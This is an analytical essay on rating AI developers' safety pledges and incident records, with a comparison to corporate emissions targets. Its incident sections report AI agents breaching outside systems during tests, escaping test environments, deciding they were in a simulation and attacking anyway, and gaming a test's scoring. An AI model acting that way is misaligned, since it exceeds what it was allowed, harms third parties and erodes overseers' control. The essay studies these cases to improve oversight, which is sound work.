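Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with one under which it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning behind such a condition is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take its place.

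That September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a broader version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, but that building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's middle way is to stay competitive and make safety something companies compete on, which he calls a "race to the top". He also called for the whole industry to slow down. According to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

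Critics think this reasoning is too lenient on Anthropic. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic committed to only one step on its own, which was to let outsiders watch it. Slowing down still depended on other companies, an antitrust exemption from the US government and, eventually, negotiations with authoritarian states. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the newsletter writer thezvi argued that Anthropic's race to the top also pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence, and that the company could set a good example from second place.

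Anthropic already had competitors when it made its original pledge, and a rater could have foreseen that they would make a pause painful. A rater who gave the pledge full credit therefore gave too much, even though Anthropic may be right that pausing alone would achieve little and may have been wise to change the pledge. The same applies to the other three companies, although their reasons may differ.

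These pledges have become lapsed targets, which a company drops or stops reporting on, so nobody learns the outcome. Corporate emissions targets have the same problem. A count of broken promises would leave out the four pause pledges, because the companies changed their rules before they had to decide whether to pause. If a rater counts only pledges that came due, companies can protect their records by withdrawing the ones they expect to break.

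A company that weakens its written pledge may still pause when it has reason to. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026, soon after the reviewers had criticised it for weakening its commitment. By then its agents had breached Hugging Face, which gave it an immediate reason to stop. A rater could reasonably give more credit for the pause than for any earlier statement about what the company would do in an emergency.

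### Promises to let evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI made a promise that would help raters check many of their other promises. Amodei proposed that each frontier company give a permanent team of outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models.

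Amodei's terms were unusually specific. As Infobae described them, evaluators would have desks in Anthropic's offices, badges, company computers and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. Amodei compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which a regulator's staff work alongside the bank's employees.

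Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Anthropic would give evaluators this much access on its own. Altman welcomed the idea and promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither promise seems to have included a date.

#### Anthropic's first steps

Anthropic named its first evaluator within a week. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company said that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluation. Anthropic repeated that embedded evaluators should have access comparable to an employee's, but said many of the details were still being worked out.

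The choice of Accenture raised doubts about the evaluation's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding, which would avoid part of this problem.

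As late as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control in negotiations over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees observe the evaluators at work, which would presumably make it harder for other staff to speak frankly to them.

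Both companies disputed parts of this account. OpenAI told Reuters that it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could say whether it had made major redactions. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models operate. If Faculty, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, counts as a new firm, it would start with less freedom to publish than Amodei had promised.

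On November 5, METR published a report that a rater could easily mistake for delivery on this pledge. The report, based on internal data and interviews with staff, found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) included a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who said that the work had begun well before the September commitment and was separate from it. He said that METR had complete independence in forming its conclusions, but also that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check. The report shows that Anthropic will give outsiders sensitive data for a particular study, but Amodei had promised permanent access.

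#### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI went further in signing agreements. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four outside groups:

- **Apollo Research:** six people will work at OpenAI for four months, checking whether models try to undermine their developers' controls and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR:** its staff will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.
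- **Transluce:** its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work.
- **Goodfire:** its researchers will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

This is considerably more access than outsiders had after the Hugging Face breach. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the breach had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's. Four months should allow a more careful investigation.

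But assessors in the pilots can see much less than an employee can. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi noted that the assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed.

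As thezvi observed, none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which is the most serious gap for a rater. Amodei had put this check first among an evaluator's tasks. Without it, a rater will still have to rely on OpenAI's own reports of whether it monitors its models as widely as it says, or sends alerts within 30 minutes.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the arrangement a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said that before he left he had seen outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and had asked colleagues why any negotiation was needed when Altman had already made a public commitment. The three know the company well, but they also have a dispute with it: OpenAI reportedly fired them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Mother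 Jones was also critical, and disclosed that its parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations. The researchers' main complaint doesn't depend on trusting them, though, because the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors set out many of the limits.

The agreements also have strengths. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work essential to the agreement. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI calls the pilots a first phase, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow their pilot with a longer assessment and broader access in early 2027. A rater shouldn't yet record the promise as either kept or broken.

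### Which pledges companies keep

Companies seem more likely to keep a pledge when it requires little of them. Most companies that signed the Seoul commitments wrote a framework, and every company that signed the White House commitments described what its models can do. The promises to pause and to set aside a fifth of all computing power would have required far more. Companies weakened the first, and there is disagreement about whether the second was kept.

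Cost does not always predict whether a company keeps a pledge. A scheme that rewards people for reporting vulnerabilities is cheap for most companies of this size, yet Wang and colleagues found no evidence that eight of the 16 had met that commitment. OpenAI's wider monitoring is expensive because it uses a lot of computing power, but the company says it has gone ahead. It did so just after a breach, when it badly needed better monitoring itself. Cost probably matters less when a company expects to benefit from keeping its promise.

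Setting a date and a measurable goal also seems to make a pledge more likely to be kept, but it is hard to tell how much. It also makes failure easier to see, which biases the record. A company that makes only vague promises will rarely be seen to break one, so it can look more reliable than a company that makes precise promises.

OpenAI's pilots with four assessors show how much a pledge's wording matters. Under the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, OpenAI agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Four assessors more than meet that commitment, unless the government objects to their terms. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted OpenAI's statement that the pilots support its commitments under the accord. But thezvi noticed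 that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's more demanding promise from earlier that month. The same agreements therefore count as fulfilling the accord's pledge early and Altman's only partly, and a company that can choose which pledge to report on will naturally choose the easier one.

The evidence that outside checks make developers more likely to keep their pledges is even weaker, because few of these pledges had such checks. Public visibility alone wasn't enough to make xAI report on Grok 4 at release, or to make six Seoul signatories publish a framework. An auditor with regular access or a law that binds companies to their frameworks might have more influence.

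Eight pledges are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The Seoul promise demanded little of companies, had a deadline and was easy to check, while the pause pledges were demanding, conditional and hard to check. Any of these differences could explain why the Seoul promise and the pause pledges had different outcomes. OpenAI made four of the eight pledges on its own and two more with other companies. The eight are also not a random sample, because reporters are more likely to write about a broken promise than one a company quietly keeps, and a company that promises nothing doesn't appear at all. A percentage calculated from the table would give a false impression of precision.

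The record supports at most a rough ranking of pledges by reliability. A rater can expect most companies to publish a document they have promised, especially if there is a deadline. The rater should be much more doubtful about a promise to give up a competitive advantage at some unknown future time, even if the company was sincere when it made the promise.

Companies could easily produce better records. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies specify what evidence would show they had met a commitment, and suggest that they report what they have done about each commitment six months after making it. If Anthropic and OpenAI followed that suggestion for their promises on embedded evaluators, their reports would be due in March 2027.

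## What past incidents can and cannot show

Incidents have already happened, which makes them look like firmer evidence than pledges, but they can lower a company's grade only if somebody notices them and makes them public. The rater then has to decide which company was responsible, how serious the incident was, and how much activity to compare it with. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google reached outside systems without authorization, and the public learned of these cases in very different ways.

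### Who noticed, and when the public heard

| Case | When it happened | How the developer learned | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Its own alert on July 19, connected to Hugging Face on July 20 | July 16 (Hugging Face), July 21 (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's models and three organisations | April to July | Its own review, July 23–24 | July 30 |
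| Meta's model and one company | By late July | Apparently from its testing partner, late July | Early August |
| Google's model and three companies | May | Apparently from its testing partner, late July | September 18 |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company made the connection on July 20, and the link became public the next day.

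OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for incidents in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Within two days, the company had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The first two affected organisations it reached had not noticed anything. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have found these incidents much later or not at all.

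On July 27, Anthropic notified Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment its models had been using. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told all the affected developers about the problem in late July. Meta acknowledged its case on August 5, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google confirmed its case on September 18, after a *Wall Street Journal* report. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended.

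The public may know much of what it does about Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's agents because one company, Hugging Face, noticed an intruder. A rating based on incidents depends on this kind of luck. Google's incident and at least one of Anthropic's had already happened when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its July index, but the reviewers couldn't have known about them.

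A company can also see an event without understanding it. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The people leading the response to a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant the earlier activity was, and the company restarted its tests within days.

The number of known incidents keeps changing while a company investigates. On July 28, OpenAI said that it had found a small number of other cases, none as severe as the Hugging Face breach. By late September, the public had learned that OpenAI's agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including US government ones, according to the Axios article *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). Sam Altman said that the review had gone more slowly than the company would have liked. *Anthropic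 Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth Anthropic case in September. A rater who compared the companies in August would have had to redo the comparison by October.

Outside investigators can help, but the terms of their work limit what they find. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to look only at events from July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warning signs in May and June fell outside that period, so a rater has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of them.

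### Why a raw count can punish honesty

The number of incidents a rater sees is roughly the true number times the share detected times the share of those made public. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, detects 90% of them and publishes all of those. Another has 30, detects 20% and publishes half of those. The rater sees nine incidents at the first developer and three at the second, so the second looks safer even though it had three times as many incidents. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

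Anthropic and Google provide a real example of this problem. On September 17, a rater would have counted four incidents at Anthropic and no breaches at Google. A day later, the rater would have counted three at Google. Google's models had not become more dangerous in that time, and Google had apparently known about the breaches for about seven weeks.

The gap between what a company knows and what it publishes could be large. California sued OpenAI on November 16, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that the complaint accuses the company of disclosing 27 loss-of-control incidents publicly while telling investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the allegations, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. A rater who compared the higher figure with another company's public count would be comparing what OpenAI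 told investigators with what the other company chose to publish.

One remedy is to grade how a developer handles an incident separately from the incident itself. The Future of Life Institute's index partly does this, with a separate indicator for reporting serious incidents and notifying governments. A rater could also measure the time between discovery and disclosure. Anthropic took six days after identifying its three incidents, while Google took about seven weeks if it learned of its case from Irregular. OpenAI took a day, but it had less choice because Hugging Face had already announced the breach and was investigating it.

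Credit for disclosing an incident shouldn't cancel the penalty for it, since a company that promptly reports losing control of an agent has still lost control of it. It makes more sense to penalise concealment heavily enough that a company expects a worse rating if it hides an incident than if it reports it. This works only if outsiders have a fair chance of finding out about hidden incidents, through victims, auditors, leaks or the courts.

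METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs would reduce the advantage a company gains by not looking for incidents, if someone outside the company checked whether the logs were complete.

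### Whose incident it was

The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests involving Irregular, and in each case the model had internet access that it shouldn't have had. Irregular described the problem in Google's case as the same one that had affected other AI companies. A rater who treats these as independent failures therefore overstates the evidence. They are closer to one fault at a shared supplier, so they are better evidence of how the industry runs its tests than of how the three developers differ.

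The developers are still partly responsible, because they chose the supplier and let powerful models run in its environments. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking internet access beforehand and monitoring the logs during the tests. It argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its own. A rater interested in accountability should probably hold the company to that. For prediction, it matters more whether the fault remains, and Irregular says it has fixed all known issues on its side.

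OpenAI has fewer grounds for blaming someone else for the Hugging Face breach, because it was running the tests internally and its models broke through the controls that were supposed to keep them offline. Press reports can blur this difference. Hindustan Times lists OpenAI among the companies that had disclosed incidents involving Irregular, and a hurried reader could assume that the Hugging Face breach was one of those incidents.

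Responsibility for incidents gets harder to assign once customers use a model. If a business gives an agent too much access and the agent deletes its records, the business, the maker of the agent software and the developer of the model may all have contributed. Blaming the developer for every such incident will penalise the companies with the most customers, but ignoring these cases would leave out much of what goes wrong in ordinary use.

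### How bad it was

METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the two scales METR uses to grade agent incidents. The overreach scale measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. The deceptiveness scale measures what the agent did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Neither measures harm to victims, so a rater who wants to count it needs a third scale.

Anthropic's three incidents show why these need separate scores. In each one, a model gained unauthorized access to a real organisation's systems after Anthropic had told it that it was in a simulation. Opus 4.7 came to recognise that its target was real, but none of its four runs stopped for that reason. Mythos 5 suspected early on that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it wasn't. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, though it had already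 gone too far. The three models' behaviour gives quite different reasons for concern about the next model.

A short summary can leave out such differences. ETV Bharat reported that Anthropic's Claude did not stop, whereas Google's Gemini, by Google's account, stopped itself in each case. Opus 4.7 did not stop, but Anthropic's newest model did. Anthropic saw a pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison. The warning is sensible because each model faced a different scenario.

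The amount of access an agent gains can also be a poor guide to harm. OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, Axios reported. Yet Hugging Face said the only customer content they accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the tests, according to IBTimes UK. Altman called the breach the most severe incident OpenAI had seen. That seems closer to the truth than the fairly minor rating it would get based on customer data alone, because agents with that much control could have done far more damage if they had pursued a different goal.

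In a rating meant to predict harm, an agent's overreach and deceptiveness are probably more useful than the damage it did, because the damage depends a good deal on what the agent happened to reach. A rating meant to hold a company accountable must also count the damage.

### What incident databases collect and miss

Public databases save raters some work, but they mostly collect incidents that someone has already reported. For example, one entry on the AI Incident Database's *Gemini 3.5* page is based on two reports that a coding agent caused an outage and fabricated recovery records. The database lists the parties by role, such as developer or affected user, which helps raters judge who was responsible.

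The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs an incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. Two of its entries appear to describe the same breach by Meta's model. *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) classes the event as harm to property and disruption of operations, but *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites a person familiar with the matter who said that the model did change the company's internal systems.

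By contrast, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) covers all three organisations that Anthropic's models breached in a single entry. A rater who counted entries would give Meta two incidents and Anthropic one, although Meta's model breached one company and Anthropic's three. The monitor dates the Anthropic entry September 1, so a count by entry date would place an April incident in September.

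Headlines can also lead a rater to count the same breach twice. On August 5, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) reported unauthorized actions by Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's disclosure six days earlier had also included Mythos 5, so a rater would have to check whether any of the "new" breaches were already in the count.

Unpublished incidents are a bigger gap. According to Mills's unnamed sources, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in September in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Many had not become public. A database that relies on published reports can't correct for this, however carefully its editors remove duplicates.

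### Exposure and small numbers

Mills reported that the companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so a count of tens of thousands of episodes does not necessarily mean that a large share of tests went wrong. If 5% of 400,000 runs go wrong, the result is 20,000 episodes. The actual count includes failed attempts and tests in which the company was trying to make the model misbehave, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm outside the company. A developer that doubled its testing would roughly double its count even if its models did not change.

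To compare developers, a rater therefore has to divide incidents by exposure, the amount of use over which they occurred. Exposure could mean users, test runs or agent-hours (one agent working for one hour). None of these is perfect, because an agent is much more likely to cause trouble on an impossible hacking task than on a spreadsheet. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorized message board.

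Even with comparable hours, small incident counts leave a lot of uncertainty. Suppose developer A has 2 incidents in 10 million agent-hours and developer B has 1 in 1 million. A has more incidents but a lower rate, 0.2 per million hours against 1 per million. A rater can use the Poisson distribution to see how far chance could explain the difference. It gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently at a constant average rate.

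For A, the 95% interval for the average number of incidents runs from 0.24 to 7.2. If the average were 0.24, two or more incidents would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 7.2, two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Over 10 million hours, this is about 0.02 to 0.72 incidents per million hours. The table shows this result and some others.

| Incidents | Agent-hours | Rate per million hours | 95% interval |
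|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (developer A) | 10 million | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.72 |
| 1 (developer B) | 1 million | 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 0 | 1 million | 0 | up to 3 |
| 20 | 100 million | 0.2 | 0.12 to 0.31 |
| 10 | 10 million | 1 | 0.48 to 1.8 |

Nearly all of A's interval lies inside B's, although B's extends much higher. This overlap doesn't prove that the two rates are equal, but a direct calculation doesn't show that they differ either. If A and B had the same true rate, each of the three incidents would have a 1 in 11 chance of happening at B, because B has an eleventh of the combined hours. The chance of at least one happening at B would then be 1 − (10/11)³, or about 25%. A rater shouldn't rank two developers on a difference that could so easily arise by chance. In the last two rows, which have the same observed rates but ten times the exposure, the intervals no longer overlap.

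A clean record also leaves the true incident rate uncertain. If the true rate is r per hour, the chance of seeing no incidents in n hours is e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So at 95% confidence, zero incidents in n hours is compatible with a rate of up to about 3/n. A developer with no incidents in a million hours could have a true rate of 3 per million, three times B's estimated rate. To show at the same confidence level that its rate is below 0.1 per million, it would need about 30 million hours without an incident.

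Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about 2 per 100,000, with a 95% Poisson interval of roughly 0.4 to 6. That interval assumes the incidents were independent, but they shared a common fault, and four of the six runs involved reached the same organisation in the same scenario. The real uncertainty is therefore probably wider. Counting the Hugging Face breach once for each of the hundreds of agents that took part would make even less sense.

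The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the first disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, two in nine days, did not establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

### Safety tests as a substitute

Safety tests avoid several of these problems. A tester knows how many runs there were and doesn't have to wait for a victim to notice a failure. Tests also produce enough failures to compare. According to Mills, Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in one experiment. At that rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 150 attempts. The company stressed that the model couldn't complete the task without escaping, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it would try to escape in ordinary work.

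A test can also mislead if the model recognises it as a test, because the model could learn to behave well only when it is being tested. Its score would then look better than its behaviour in use. Anthropic's incidents show that a model may also behave worse when it believes the situation isn't real. Mythos 5 reasoned that its attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, decided that it was in a simulation, and went ahead.

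OpenAI's agents also tried to work out how the test would score them. Some had already found the answer they needed but believed the scoring program would reject it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for days. They were wrong about how OpenAI's version of the program worked. A test score can therefore partly reflect a model's guesses about the test, and a rater who sees only the score can't tell how much.

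Test results will probably become less reliable as models get better at telling tests from real work. Raters can reduce this problem by preferring tests that closely resemble ordinary use and by asking developers how often a model's written reasoning mentions the possibility of a test. They can also compare test results with logs from actual use. If a model behaves much better in tests than in the logs, raters should give the test score little weight. Past incidents remain useful because they show what models did on real systems.

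### Harms without precedent

The 3/n rule also shows that a clean record proves little about the risk of catastrophe. If nine developers had each run advanced systems for three years without causing a catastrophe, those 27 developer-years would still be compatible with a rate of 11% per developer per year, or about one catastrophe a year across the group. Even this assumes that next year's models will be no more dangerous than those of the last three years, which is hard to believe.

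Before July 2026, the public record contained no breach like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI called "an unprecedented cyber incident", so a rater who counted such breaches would have found none and learned nothing from the count. OpenAI had better evidence in its own logs, which had recorded agents getting around their restrictions since May. Smaller incidents can warn of larger ones when both have the same cause, such as weak isolation or staff who don't act on alerts.

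People in the industry disagree about how useful the breach is for predicting future incidents. Mills reported that some at OpenAI see it as a one-off because the company has improved its controls and the test was unusual. Other AI executives and safety researchers have little confidence that companies can prevent all such behaviour, since models keep finding routes that people didn't think of.

An episode on September 20 gives some support to the sceptics. California alleges that an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during a training run, after the company had tightened its security. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. If so, detection had improved since the summer, but the company was still slow to stop a run after an alert. This agent only reached an outside chatbot, but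 the same delay would matter much more with a more capable model.

The same record is a poor guide to harms with different causes. A developer could keep every agent inside its test environment for years and still release a model that helps someone make a biological weapon.

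## How climate ratings credit targets before results exist

Many corporate emissions targets have already expired, so researchers can count how many companies met them and check what happened to the ratings of those that didn't. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) did this in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* for 1,041 companies whose targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met their targets, 88 failed, and 320 let their targets lapse without stating the outcome.

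The data come from CDP, a non-profit that surveys companies about their climate impact every year. The researchers kept only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's scope 1 emissions (from sources it owns or controls) or scope 2 emissions (from the electricity and heat it buys). Companies reported their own progress, and the researchers classed a company as failed if it missed any of its targets. They checked this classification against actual emissions and found that companies classed as failed had cut theirs by less than the successful ones.

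### Credit for announcing, no clear penalty for missing

Environmental scores from two rating agencies, MSCI and Refinitiv's Asset4, rose significantly after companies announced these targets. Long-term media sentiment about the companies' environmental record also improved, but their share prices did not change significantly in response.

Jiang and colleagues compared how scores changed at companies that missed their targets and at companies that met them. On average, the companies that missed saw no significant fall in either agency's environmental score or in media sentiment. Investors didn't react significantly either, whether by selling shares or by filing more shareholder proposals on the environment.

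One reason may be that few people heard about the failures. Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed. Only 26 of the 78 companies acknowledged the failure, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missed". The media covered three of the 88 failures (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear), and all three companies had admitted the failure in their own reports.

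After articles on their missed targets, Kraft Heinz's shares fell by 5.8% and FedEx's by 4.2%, relative to what Jiang and colleagues expected. Both companies also received shareholder proposals on the environment the following year. Two companies' share prices over about two weeks are weak evidence, but the researchers reasonably worry that the public may punish companies that admit failure more than those that hide it. A rater who counts disclosed AI incidents also risks penalizing developers that report incidents more than those that hide them.

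The researchers tested four other explanations for the missing penalty:

- **Earlier news:** raters and investors might have reacted already, when companies reported in 2018 and 2019 that they were falling behind. The researchers found no such reaction.
- **Ambition:** raters might have forgiven companies that missed very demanding targets. But companies that missed unambitious targets mostly escaped penalties as well.
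- **The pandemic:** raters might have excused failures in 2020. The result held when the researchers dropped the industries whose revenue had changed most.
- **Relevance:** emissions might not matter much in some industries. The result also held among companies in high-emitting industries.

The one exception was that MSCI's environmental score fell significantly for companies that missed unambitious targets, relative to companies that met their targets. This would be a sensible way to rate, because missing an easy target is more informative about a company than missing a hard one. However, the result could be due to chance, since the researchers made dozens of comparisons and Asset4's scores didn't show the same pattern.

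The lack of a penalty is also less certain than the reward for announcing a target. Only 88 companies failed, so the study could have missed a small penalty. CDP gave investors the outcomes in October 2021, and the agencies had little time to respond before the ratings data ended that year. Companies that set targets may also improve their climate reporting or management at the same time, and the rise in ratings after announcements may partly be a response to that. Still, the study is good evidence that raters gave companies credit for setting targets and did not promptly withdraw it when the targets were missed.

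### What lapsed targets do to the success rate

The share of companies that kept their promises depends heavily on what a rater does with the 320 lapsed targets.

| Treatment of lapsed targets | Companies that kept their targets | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as failures | 633 of 1,041 | 61% |
| Leave them out | 633 of 721 | 88% |
| Estimate how many were met | About 751 of 1,041 | 72% |

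The third row is based on a check by Jiang and colleagues, who compared lapsed targets for absolute emissions with the emissions companies reported for 2020. They found that 63.2% of these companies would have missed their targets. If the same was true of all 320, about 118 met a target without saying so. This estimate is rough because the researchers couldn't do the same check for targets set relative to output or revenue.

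The lapsed group probably includes both companies that dropped targets they expected to miss and companies that replaced theirs with more ambitious ones for later years. Only 15% of the companies stopped reporting on their targets in 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain most of the lapses.

Leaving out lapsed targets raises some industries' success rates more than others'. Of 28 energy companies, 15 achieved their targets, 2 failed and 11 let them lapse. A rater who ignored the 11 would report a success rate of 88% for the industry, the same as for the whole sample. Counting them as failures would lower it to 54%.

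Companies in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a carbon price let targets lapse more often. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies may be under more pressure to succeed, which makes quietly dropping a target more attractive than missing it. Another possibility they raise is that companies elsewhere report their achievements less accurately. Lapses were less common in countries with more press freedom and among companies whose emissions got more media coverage. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a disclosure rule may do little to stop targets from lapsing unless somebody follows up on them.

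### Validating targets and removing commitments

The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), a charity that sets standards for corporate climate targets, follows up on one kind of lapse, which is a company's failure to submit a target after committing to set one. Its process for net-zero pledges has had three steps. A company publicly commits to setting a target, then has 24 months to submit a detailed one, which SBTi checks against what climate science requires. SBTi lists the target as validated if it passes, and marks the commitment as removed if the company misses the deadline.

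SBTi used to delete companies that missed their deadlines from its list, so visitors couldn't tell a broken commitment from one never made. According to S&P Global, SBTi announced in November 2022 that it would keep these companies on its dashboard with the label "commitment removed", and it gave them a grace period until July 2023.

In March 2024, SBTi applied the label to the net-zero commitments of 239 companies. They included Microsoft, Procter & Gamble, Unilever and Walmart, which all said they were still pursuing aggressive emissions cuts, according to the corporate sustainability publication Trellis (2024). Bloomberg reported that the 239 were among 590 companies with net-zero pledges, so about 41% had missed the deadline just to submit a plan. That is somewhat worse than the record of the AI developers that promised at Seoul to publish a safety framework.

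According to edie, the same review also gave a much more favourable figure, with 84% of the companies it analysed having set a target or having one validated. That figure seems to include near-term targets, which nearly 60% of the 239 removed companies had. A company can therefore count as a success for its near-term target even if the review also counts it as a failure for not having a plan to reach net zero.

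Few companies have finished the process since receiving the label. Trellis' *After their net-zero pledges expired, most companies set a course without SBTi* found that only 17 of the 239 had later gotten net-zero targets validated. The label shows that a company didn't do what it had told SBTi it would do, but it is poor evidence that the company has given up on cutting emissions, because some were using other guidelines.

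The label also works only if people check it. RNZ (2025) quoted Pii-Tuulia Nikula, a sustainable business researcher, as saying that several New Zealand companies had publicised joining the scheme and then let their commitments expire without announcing it. Air New Zealand, by contrast, made headlines when it announced that it would not meet its 2030 target.

All these removals concern companies that failed to submit a target. A company whose validated target later proved too hard faced no equivalent check under SBTi's old rules. That will change with version 2.0 of its Corporate Net-Zero Standard, which takes effect on January 31, 2027. According to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026), companies will set targets in five-year cycles and have their progress assessed at the end of each cycle. Companies in Category A, which face the stricter rules, will also need a third party to check the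 evidence.

Under these rules, a new target will still earn validation before any results exist, but a missed one should at least leave a record. The penalty may be mild, though. BDO's *SBTi releases final Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* describes a "best-efforts" approach that recognises that outside factors can affect progress. That is fair to a company whose electricity grid still relies on fossil fuels, but it also gives companies an incentive to blame outside factors for missed targets.

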